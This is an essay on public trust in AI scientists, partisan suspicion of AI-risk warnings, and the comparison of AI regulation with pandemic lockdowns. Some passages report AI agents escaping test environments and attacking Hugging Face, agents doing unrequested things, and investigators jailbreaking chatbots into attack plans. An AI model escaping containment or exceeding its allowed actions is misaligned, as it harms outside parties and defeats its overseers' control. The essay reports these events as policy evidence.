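*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The data came from the Annenberg centre's online panel, a random sample of American adults weighted to match the population. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate scientists. In February 2024, 1,555 people answered questions about AI scientists and scientists in general, and 1,716 did so a year later. In an earlier round, in March 2023, 1,638 panel members reported which media they followed.

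The scale, called Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation, has 13 statements, each scored from 1 to 5. It covers whether scientists seem credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their errors, and whether their work is beneficial. Unfavourable statements are scored in reverse, so a higher number always means a better opinion. The last row of the table is a simple average of the rows above it.

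| Opinion (5 = most favourable) | AI 2024 | AI 2025 | Science 2025 | Climate 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Do not feel superior | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Do not create unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
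| Give unbiased conclusions | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Overcome their biases | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Benefit the country | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Act against fraud | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Average | 2.90 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

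In 2025 AI scientists scored below scientists in general on every statement. The difference was largest on trustworthiness, at 0.59 points, compared with 0.26 on competence. Most people seem to think that AI scientists are competent, but are less sure that they can be trusted.

The lowest score in the table is for unintended consequences. People who think AI research creates new problems already agree with much of an AI safety warning, whatever they think of the person giving it, so a low opinion of AI scientists is a poor measure of disbelief in their warnings. The survey also did not separate university researchers from company researchers, and respondents may have been thinking mostly of the people who make ChatGPT.

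Walter and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives, which is similar but not identical to comparing Democrats with Republicans. Liberals gave higher ratings in every case. The gap was 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general in both years. For AI scientists it was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in opinions of climate scientists, 17 per cent for scientists in general in 2025, and 2 per cent for AI scientists. It also predicted support for federal funding of science in general and of climate science, but not of AI research.

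People's choice of media also mattered less for their opinion of AI scientists. With ideology held constant, people who followed Fox News more had a lower opinion of climate scientists and of scientists in general, but by 2025 the link between following Fox News and opinion of AI scientists was not statistically significant. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) announced the results, Walter said AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

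By a rough estimate, the gap is narrow because liberals trusted AI scientists less than other scientists, while conservatives distrusted both groups about equally. If liberals and conservatives stood about equally far from the overall average, then in 2025 liberals would have given scientists in general about 3.7 and AI scientists about 3.1, while conservatives would have given them about 2.9 and 2.8. Carryover could explain the conservative scores, but so could a distrust of all scientists that predates 2020.

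Many followers of alternative-health media presumably rejected COVID vaccines, so their views might help show whether AI experts are distrusted in the same way as health officials. In 2024, heavier users of these outlets had a lower opinion of AI scientists but not a significantly lower opinion of scientists in general, while in 2025 the reverse was true.

Surveys in 2026 covered AI companies more than AI researchers, and their results reverse the party pattern that COVID left. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026), which reported on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations. By May 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable opinion of them, while Republicans' opinion had improved. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in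 American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively, The Next Web (2026) reported. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If distrust of AI companies made people dismiss AI warnings, Democrats should dismiss them more often than Republicans do, not less.

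Party averages can mislead about individuals, but a second poll that month provides some evidence about them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since those figures add up to 147 per cent, at least 47 per cent of the public must both distrust the executives and share the concern.

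### The suspicion that warnings serve profit

In the same weeks, several Republicans in Congress said they disbelieved the warnings because of the companies' motives. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking", or the pursuit of profit through government favours, and thought giant companies wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) also quotes Rick Scott of Florida, who said businesses had asked him for regulation when he was governor and took this to mean that they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products.

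House members told Fox News similar things, Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*. Troy Downing of Montana asked why executives who could stop the work in "their own shops" were turning to the government. Another Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House's AI task force, disagreed. He called the recent incidents warning shots and wanted Congress to act soon.

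In October, shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). He objected that the company was inviting ordinary Americans to share in its growth while telling them that its technology might lead to human extinction (Li Dan 2026, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn).

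Distrust also comes from the left. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, argues that AI companies are burning through investors' money and that this may be the real reason they want to slow down. It describes the coordination that Amodei proposed as a cartel.

None of the remarks quoted here mentions the pandemic, and Scott's remark is about a job he left in January 2019. Suspicion of big companies that ask for regulation is much older than COVID. Cruz and *The American Prospect* share that suspicion, so it probably has little to do with lockdowns.

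AI rules may protect companies that are already big, because audits and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. But rules limited to frontier models would spare most start-ups, because very few companies can afford to train such models. The rivals at risk would be a handful of firms trying to catch up.

The companies would have to weigh that gain against some real drawbacks. Amodei's plan would delay Anthropic's products and put outside inspectors in its offices, and the company's share-sale documents show that it was worried about future regulation, as Bonifacic (2026) describes in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Altman said he would not take OpenAI public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". Wimbish and Dayen would no doubt reply that a company with weak finances might welcome a respectable excuse to put off going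 public.

Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei called for federal rules in a new essay. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day he shared it. A share price can jump on any one day for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that regulation would be good for Anthropic.

Anthropic's handling of its own bad news is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are advertising. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September and did not mention incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), the company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post on a Friday evening. A business that profited from frightening stories would be unlikely to release one at that time. Anthropic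 said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete, but one official complained that it had been "hiding the ball".

The best support for the suspicion of capture comes from the details of proposed rules. Li reported that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote in October that a draft government plan from May 2026 would have required a 60-day official evaluation of frontier models. Citing press reports, the senators said the evaluation became voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Anthropic then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws and counted an incident as catastrophic only if it caused at least 50 deaths. It backed away from parts of the bill after criticism. Curi adds that the company says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal ones replace them, and that some state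 laws also define catastrophe by a number of deaths.

The companies probably do want rules that suit them, which is a reason to let someone else write the rules. But their self-interest has little bearing on whether the danger exists, just as an oil company's lobbying over emissions limits is not evidence against global warming.

Downing asked why they don't simply stop. Budd gave a fairly good answer while arguing against a slowdown, which is that China is not slowing down. A single American company that stopped would also lose its customers to American rivals, and the danger would remain. This explains why a sincere executive might ask for rules that bind everyone, but it also gives an insincere one a permanent excuse for carrying on.

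A better test is whether people who gain nothing from the companies give the same warning. Coxon gave up unvested shares to give it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) groups Coxon with other insiders, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who both left OpenAI in 2024. Those two are weaker examples because Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have spent their careers mainly in universities, have warned of extinction for years.

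Sceptics can say that professors gain attention and grants from alarm, and David Sacks, the investor whom Trump made his AI adviser, has alleged an organised campaign. These accusations differ from the charge of a profit motive, which cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio say what they say. Their independence does not make them right, however. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who do not run AI companies either, argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread.

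### Comparing AI with a pandemic

People who wanted the public to take AI risk seriously were among the first to compare it with a pandemic. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023, less than three weeks after the federal government ended the COVID public health emergency. The signatories included academics such as Hinton and Bengio and company executives such as Altman and Amodei.

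David Moschella criticized the comparison a few days later in *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have included large technology companies. He objected that a virus should be contained or eradicated, while AI is a valuable tool that people want to use. He also said that the authorities had handled COVID badly and that the CDC had sent mixed messages and lost the trust of many Americans, so nobody should want similar bodies to oversee AI. He thought climate change was a closer match because its risks build slowly and governments have time to respond.

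The statement ranked two dangers by importance and did not claim that AI resembles a virus, so Moschella's first objection does not apply. His point about speed was reasonable in 2023 but looks weaker after hundreds of AI agents attacked a company within six days. His remark about the CDC matters most for how people receive a warning. The signatories meant "pandemics" to stand for a danger that everyone takes seriously, but the word reminded Moschella of an agency that people had stopped believing.

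Matt Shumer, the founder of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool, published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay of about 5,000 words, in February 2026. He compared the moment to early 2020, when few people were talking about the virus that was about to upend their lives, and said AI's disruption would be "much bigger". The essay drew more than 60 million views in two days, according to a critical article in RealClearWorld by Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel.

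Buccino argues that the parallel fails because almost nobody was talking about COVID before it arrived, whereas everybody is talking about AI. He also complains that Shumer describes no way for AI to do harm except by taking jobs, while anyone can understand how a pandemic kills. The second complaint is stronger, because people can talk about a danger for years without preparing for it, but someone told to expect something worse than COVID will want to know how it would harm them. Buccino does want some regulation, such as mandatory testing of high-risk systems that federal agencies buy, but he thinks apocalyptic talk helps companies claim that only they understand AI well enough to police it.

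Readers also had reasons to doubt Shumer himself. He sells an AI product, and in 2024 outside testers could not reproduce the scores he had announced for the model Reflection 70B.

Reminding readers of COVID may help or harm a warning, depending on which part of the pandemic they recall. In February 2020 American officials were still telling the public that the risk was low, and experts dismissed some of the amateurs who worried early. Shumer's comparison encourages readers to side with those amateurs, which a pandemic sceptic could do without trusting any official. A comparison that reminded the same reader of closed schools would make them wary of anyone who wanted new restrictions. The 2023 statement did not refer to any particular part of the pandemic.

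### Experiments on messages and messengers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. The experiments varied the content of the headlines, not the kind of expert behind them, so they cannot show whether Republicans would have believed Hinton more readily than Amodei.

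Research on other subjects suggests that who delivers a warning could matter. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that when a scientist warns about a politically charged subject, the audience may infer his politics, which can affect how credible he seems. A scientist who warned about AI in 2024 probably revealed little about how he voted. Once the president had called the risks a hoax, it became harder to give such a warning without seeming to take a political side.

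Joint statements can also change what people think of the experts, sometimes for the better. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) told Americans how widely climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The message improved people's opinions of the scientists, which accounted for part of its effect on their beliefs about the climate. The 2023 statement on AI might not work so well, because many of the experts who signed it also worked for AI companies.

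Health authorities promoting COVID vaccines had to choose between candour and reassurance. Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a vaccine that were either vague and reassuring or open about its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs.

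The equivalent for AI experts would be to admit how little anyone knows about the probability of catastrophe. Hubinger did something like this when he gave a personal estimate instead of a prediction. The analogy is loose, since he was warning people while the health authorities were trying to reassure them. If it holds, his candour may have persuaded fewer people in September 2026 but left more people willing to listen later.

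*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on COVID projections and what happens when experts turn out to be wrong. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science. AI warnings with dates, such as Amodei's six to twelve months and Coxon's end of the decade, run the same risk. Both men acknowledged that the worst might not happen, but people who already think experts raise false alarms may remember only the date.

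## The argument that AI regulation would repeat pandemic overreach

Opponents of AI regulation have compared it with the pandemic response since at least 2023. Many of them argue that people should resist AI regulation because it would repeat the errors and abuses of pandemic restrictions. Other pandemic sceptics have drawn a different lesson from COVID and want AI restrained.

### Early and more careful versions

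In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, told an interviewer that fear of AI had psychological similarities to "some of the COVID hysteria", Fortune (2023) reported. He was describing people's fear more than any proposed rule.

Roger Bate made a much more careful case in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, a January 2026 essay for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank whose founder had helped to organise the Great Barrington Declaration. He writes that before COVID he expected fears of AI to fade, as fears of railways and electricity had. The pandemic changed his mind about institutions. He says governments took extreme measures against speculative harms, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. He expects them to do the same over AI, and to use the fear of catastrophe to justify permanent control of computing and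 research. He does not deny that AI can do real harm.

Bate reports that the pandemic changed how he judges calls for AI oversight. This is some evidence that distrust carried over from COVID to AI, although people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. The other writers offer less evidence of it. Toby Young, who founded the British website Lockdown Sceptics in 2020, attacked AI warnings in a May 2026 column in The Spectator Australia, *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*. He suspects that educated liberals enjoy such warnings because the remedy is more committees, institutes and jobs for people like them. He mentions COVID only in a list of things he thinks this group managed badly, after the financial crisis and Islamist extremism.

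Some free-market writers opposed AI rules well before the pandemic. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, published a book against precautionary technology regulation in 2014. He applied the same reasoning to AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), arguing that precaution stops people from learning by trial and error and that its main harm, the loss of inventions that never get made, is invisible. His position can't have carried over from the pandemic, because he held it before 2020.

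### Lind's case for existing law

In September 2026 two articles used COVID to attack the AI warnings, but they have little else in common. Michael Lind, an American political writer, wrote the more serious one, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), for the British website UnHerd. He distinguishes three ways to govern AI: the industry can regulate itself, the government can write comprehensive new rules, or the government can rely mainly on existing law and modify it where necessary. Lind prefers the third because he thinks the other two treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, communications, commerce and national security.

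He draws support from Trump and Lina Khan, who seldom agree. Trump wrote on 19 September that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. But she also said that the country must pursue new efforts alongside existing law, so she is not really arguing against new rules.

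Some academics hold views similar to Lind's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for Lind's approach. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test before anyone had deployed them in a hospital or a bank, so no sector's regulator was responsible for them. American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into another company. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Lind might fill these gaps by modifying existing law, but a rule about how companies must contain their most capable models during tests would still be a new rule about AI.

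His argument for existing law does not depend on the comparison in the headline. Readers could accept or reject his case whatever they thought of lockdowns.

### Bauer's claim about the election

Gary Bauer, a Christian conservative who worked in Reagan's White House, is more interested in motives. In *AI Panic and COVID*, published in The Patriot Post on 15 September 2026, he asks whether the AI panic is "this election year's COVID". According to Bauer, Democratic governors used the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy, and Democrats then used it to change election laws in ways that made cheating easier and helped to defeat Trump. He thinks that Democrats and the media are now spreading fear of data centres and human extinction, and that a crash before the November midterms would give Democrats control of Congress.

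His account of the lockdowns leaves out the Republican governors who imposed them. More than forty states had issued a full stay-at-home order by early April 2020, when only 24 had Democratic governors, so at least 17 of those states had Republican governors. The few states that never issued one were all led by Republicans, but Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, was among the first in the country to close schools.

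States did make postal voting easier in 2020, under officials of both parties. The evidence contradicts Bauer's suggestion that cheating decided the result. Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said in December 2020 that the Justice Department had found no fraud large enough to have changed the outcome. A hand recount in Georgia confirmed that Biden had won the state, and judges rejected dozens of lawsuits.

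Bauer also states as fact that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, "perhaps even intentionally", though its origin remains unsettled. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. Bauer claims that Chinese officials tried to spread the virus around the world, citing an article on Firstpost, an Indian news site.

Bauer supports his claim about timing with a link to a Fox News story about a Marxist organiser who was fighting data centres in Virginia. The story may show that one activist has an agenda, but the extinction warnings came from other people, including Hinton and Bengio, who had been giving them since 2023. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July attack themselves, and Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, endorsed Amodei's essay. The warnings also continued after election day. On 30 November, Kornbluh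 (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quoted new ones from Meta's chief AI officer and from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who saw a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Democrats did campaign against data centres, as Bauer says, but they could have been exploiting a fear they did not invent.

Bauer concedes that AI has dangers and that the prudent course would be to take as much care as possible. He wants to press on because of China, which he puts six to nine months behind, and he asks readers to imagine American scientists refusing to work on the atomic bomb while Germany built one. The example is weak support for his case against regulation, because the Manhattan Project was one of the most tightly controlled research programmes the American government has ever run. It shows that a country can race a rival without leaving the work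 to private companies.

### The argument in steps

No one writer sets out the whole overreach argument. Put together from its different versions, it runs as follows:

1. Governments based pandemic restrictions on worst-case forecasts.
2. The restrictions did more harm than good and outlasted the reasons for them.
3. AI safety warnings have the same form as those forecasts.
4. AI regulation would give officials powers like the ones they used in the pandemic.
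5. People should therefore discount the warnings, or at least resist the rules.

Bate argues mainly for resisting the rules, which is a judgement about governments. Young agrees but also makes a judgement about AI itself, arguing that the warnings should be discounted.

### The forecasts behind the lockdowns

The most famous forecast came from Imperial College London, whose modellers projected on 16 March 2020 that about 510,000 people would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Both countries did take measures to slow it, yet critics have often treated these numbers as a failed prediction. Even with lockdowns, and with vaccines from December 2020, the United Kingdom recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025).

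Sceptics have better examples. When Johnson announced England's second lockdown on 31 October 2020, his scientific advisers showed the public a scenario of 4,000 deaths a day by December. That scenario came from a model whose projections were weeks old and already far too high.

But governments had reasons besides the models. The Royal Society's *COVID-19* (2023), a review by Britain's national academy of science, points out that keeping people apart to block an airborne infection was an established principle. Many governments used measures similar to those of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and some in Asia drew on their recent experience of the related diseases SARS and MERS.

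Bate's claim that the authorities repeatedly chose maximal interventions also fits the start of the pandemic poorly. The official British inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that all four governments of the United Kingdom at first failed to appreciate the threat, partly because the health department had given misleading assurances (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Hallett called February 2020 a lost month, and Johnson chaired no emergency meetings that month, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

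### Whether the restrictions worked

Much of the disagreement over lockdowns comes from studies that measure different things. A restriction can reduce infections without saving many lives in the long run, and its harms can outweigh its benefits even if it saves lives.

The Royal Society examined only how pandemic measures affected infections. It commissioned six reviews, on masks, social distancing and lockdowns, testing and tracing, border controls, ventilation and cleaning, and public communication. It also looked at Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, which used strict packages of measures and kept infections very low for about eighteen months. When it announced the results, it said such packages had "unequivocally" reduced infections.

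That is strong language for the evidence available. Researchers ran very few controlled trials of these measures, because governments were in a hurry and imposed several at once on whole countries. Most of the evidence therefore comes from observational studies, and it is more informative about packages of measures than about any single one. The Royal Society also did not assess economic or social harms, so its review is good evidence that restrictions slowed the virus but cannot show that they did more good than harm.

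In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee found no evidence that school closures, stay-at-home orders and similar measures reduced deaths, but found that they did significant damage, according to Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). Their evidence includes a comparison of the fifty states, in which stricter states did not have lower death rates. The Conservative's *In Covid's Wake*, a favourable review, lists lost jobs and income, higher public debt, and children who never went back to school among the costs. Paragon Health Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar result using an Oxford University index of how strict each state's measures were, even after adjusting COVID deaths for age and existing illness.

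Macedo and Lee stated their conclusion more cautiously in Boston Review, telling their critics that the most rigorous studies are "consistent with restrictions having no effect on mortality". An imprecise study can be consistent with both no effect and a large one.

Comparisons between states can also mislead because states with bad outbreaks had more reason to lock down. In a hypothetical case, one state has a severe early outbreak, locks down and ends with 100 deaths per 100,000 people, when it would have had 140 without the lockdown. Another state has few early cases, stays open and ends with 90. A simple comparison makes the lockdown look harmful, although it saved 40 lives per 100,000.

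Correcting for this is difficult. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and a reader disagreed over a graph in which stricter places did worse early in the epidemic and better later. Alexander thought the early pattern arose because bad outbreaks prompted strict orders, and the later one probably because the orders worked. The reader replied that lockdowns were strictest in the Northeast and on the Pacific coast and loosest in the South and the plains, so geography could explain some of the change. A letter-writer in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* objected that Macedo and Lee's statistics were too simple and their review of the science seriously flawed, but agreed that the political system had failed.

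Sceptics also cite a study from early 2022 by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, who pooled earlier research on the spring of 2020. The seven studies that compared places by the strictness of their rules found, on average, that compulsory restrictions had lowered COVID mortality by 0.2 per cent, Fortune (2022) reported, which would mean 194 lives in the United States by 20 May. In a later version the economists raised the estimate to 3.2 per cent, or about 3,100 lives by the same calculation. A sixteenfold change suggests that the estimate depends heavily on which studies are included and how they are weighted. The economists also counted any single compulsory measure as a lockdown, a much broader definition than most people use. PolitiFact noted that Hanke had repeatedly promoted false claims about the pandemic, which is a good reason to check the work but does not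 refute it.

The largest figure on the other side comes from the UK inquiry, which concluded that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a 48 per cent cut in first-wave deaths, if the government had imposed its first lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March (Tanner, 2025, *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*). The number comes from a model, so anyone who distrusts pandemic models will distrust it too. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has argued from the dates of deaths that infections were already falling before the lockdown began, because people had changed their behaviour.

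The inquiry's other findings partly support each side. It rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, and said that without it the loss of life would have been unacceptable. But it found that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It also found that none of the four governments had a plan for ending the lockdown or had adequately considered how closing schools would affect children.

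On this evidence, the first lockdowns probably saved lives where the virus was spreading fast, though perhaps fewer than their defenders believed. The case for long school closures is much weaker because the harm to children was large and the benefit was uncertain. The second premise is therefore true of some restrictions and probably false of others.

The claim that the restrictions outlasted their reasons also fits some measures better than others. Most American stay-at-home orders ended within about three months, but many city schools taught online for a year. Bate goes further, arguing that institutions rarely surrender extraordinary powers willingly. In the United States, at least, state lawmakers took powers away from them. By the autumn of 2021, more than half the states had passed laws that weakened the authority of public health officials.

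### Whether AI warnings are like pandemic forecasts

Pandemic forecasters and people who warn about AI have both asked the public to accept restrictions now to avoid a disaster that might not happen. An article in City Journal, a conservative magazine, criticised plans for AI licences and limits on computing power for resting on "speculative projections". The AI warnings are weaker than the COVID forecasts were in one respect. Epidemiologists in March 2020 could measure how quickly infections were doubling and check their forecasts against events within weeks, but nobody can measure the probability of an AI takeover in that way.

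By the autumn of 2026, though, the people giving warnings could cite observations as well as projections. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. Kornbluh reports that federal investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and a strike on the electricity grid, each in under twelve hours. Such results fall far short of extinction, but a sceptic can check them without trusting anyone's forecast.

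Events have also tested one of the sceptics' own predictions. Young argued in May that AI companies have every incentive to be safe without new rules, because a rogue chatbot that escaped from their laboratories would destroy their businesses. OpenAI's agents escaped two months later, and OpenAI is still in business. Anthropic's models had also got out of test environments, and the company told investors that it might deploy models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify. Kornbluh notes that it still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Bate similarly argues that liability, competition and reputation restrain private companies in a way that nothing restrains governments, but so far they have not restrained OpenAI or Anthropic very much.

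### What AI rules would let officials do

Proposals to regulate AI differ greatly in how much power they would give officials. Some would only require companies to report their safety practices and incidents. Others would have the government test a model before its release. Licensing would require a company to get permission before releasing a model, as drug makers must from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency, and Why the FDA* explains that this approach is attractive because companies would have to look for dangers before the public was exposed to them. A pause would temporarily stop the training of more capable models.

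The table compares an example of each with the stay-at-home orders of 2020.

| Measure | Who must obey | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order (American states, 2020) | Nearly every resident | Weeks at a time, renewable | The governor, and in many states the legislature or courts |
| Reporting duties (California's 2025 law) | A few large developers | Until repeal | The state legislature |
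| Testing before release (federal draft, May 2026) | Developers of frontier models | 60 days for each model | The president or Congress |
| Licensing on the FDA pattern | Any company releasing a model that the law covers | Until approval of each model | The agency, the courts or Congress |
| Pause (open letter, March 2023) | Developers training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The developers, or governments if they impose it |

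A stay-at-home order could stop people from going to church or visiting their parents, while each of the AI measures would apply to companies, and some to only a handful. The premise that officials would gain similar powers is plainly false for reporting duties. It is more plausible for licensing, because by refusing a license an official could keep a product from everyone who wanted to use it.

AI rules could be worse than lockdowns in one way, because emergency orders lapse while ordinary laws stay in force until somebody repeals them. But politicians have already loosened or blocked several AI rules. Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have set up a Board of Frontier Models. The European Union began revising its AI Act before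 all of it had taken effect, and in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), an essay on that revision, describes regulation as a long political give-and-take in which some rules endure and others change with the political climate.

The closest AI policy has come to pandemic overreach so far was under an administration that opposes AI regulation and whose president would soon call the risks a hoax. Londoño (2026) describes the episode in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An executive order of June 2026 set up a supposedly voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United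 States. Anthropic found no practical way to exclude only those users, so it shut the models down for everyone. Fable came back weeks later, after private negotiations.

Londoño objects that the government never published a standard for what made a model too dangerous to release or safe enough to return. It justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. Companies had no clear way to appeal, and businesses around the world that relied on the models lost them without warning. People made much the same complaints about lockdown orders. These complaints support the fourth premise better than any comparison with proposed laws does.

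Londoño dislikes approval regimes like the FDA's, but he thinks this improvised one was worse, because officials in a formal regime have to give reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. The officials had so much discretion here partly because no such law existed.

For opponents of AI licensing, the FDA's delay of COVID tests is a better pandemic precedent than the lockdowns. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is a free-market reply to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, who had said that the administration might require companies to prove advanced models safe before releasing them. It cites the FDA procedures that held up the tests in early 2020, when speed mattered most. Regulators get the blame when a drug they approved hurts someone, but hardly anyone blames them for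 people who die waiting for approval. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while an AI model may be obsolete within 10 to 15 months.

Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that rapid home tests would have prevented 117,000 deaths and added $395 billion to the economy if Americans had had them from June to the end of 2020. The estimate depends on how many people would have tested themselves and stayed home after a positive result. Even if it is several times too high, it shows that requiring permission can lead to deaths. If better AI models speed up medical research, delaying them could also lead to deaths.

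This precedent concerns the same power that licensing would create, so it is more relevant than a stay-at-home order. But it is awkward for people who think the pandemic response was hysterical, because the complaint is that officials moved too slowly against a serious danger. The comparison with drugs is also incomplete, because a bad drug harms the people who take it, while OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had not chosen to use them. Out of Control itself accepts voluntary testing, common standards and rapid responses to specific threats.

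The sceptics' description fits the most restrictive proposals best. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* attacks a Hawaii bill that would have required the state to act preventively under uncertainty and put the burden of proof on innovators. An indefinite worldwide ban on more capable models would go further, because governments would have to monitor data centres and the sale of advanced chips in every country. In R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer calls a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, since no major power will restrict itself while its rivals advance. Bate's fear of permanent control over computing is a reasonable objection to a worldwide ban, but it has little to do with requiring a company to report an accident.

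### From past mistakes to an unreal danger

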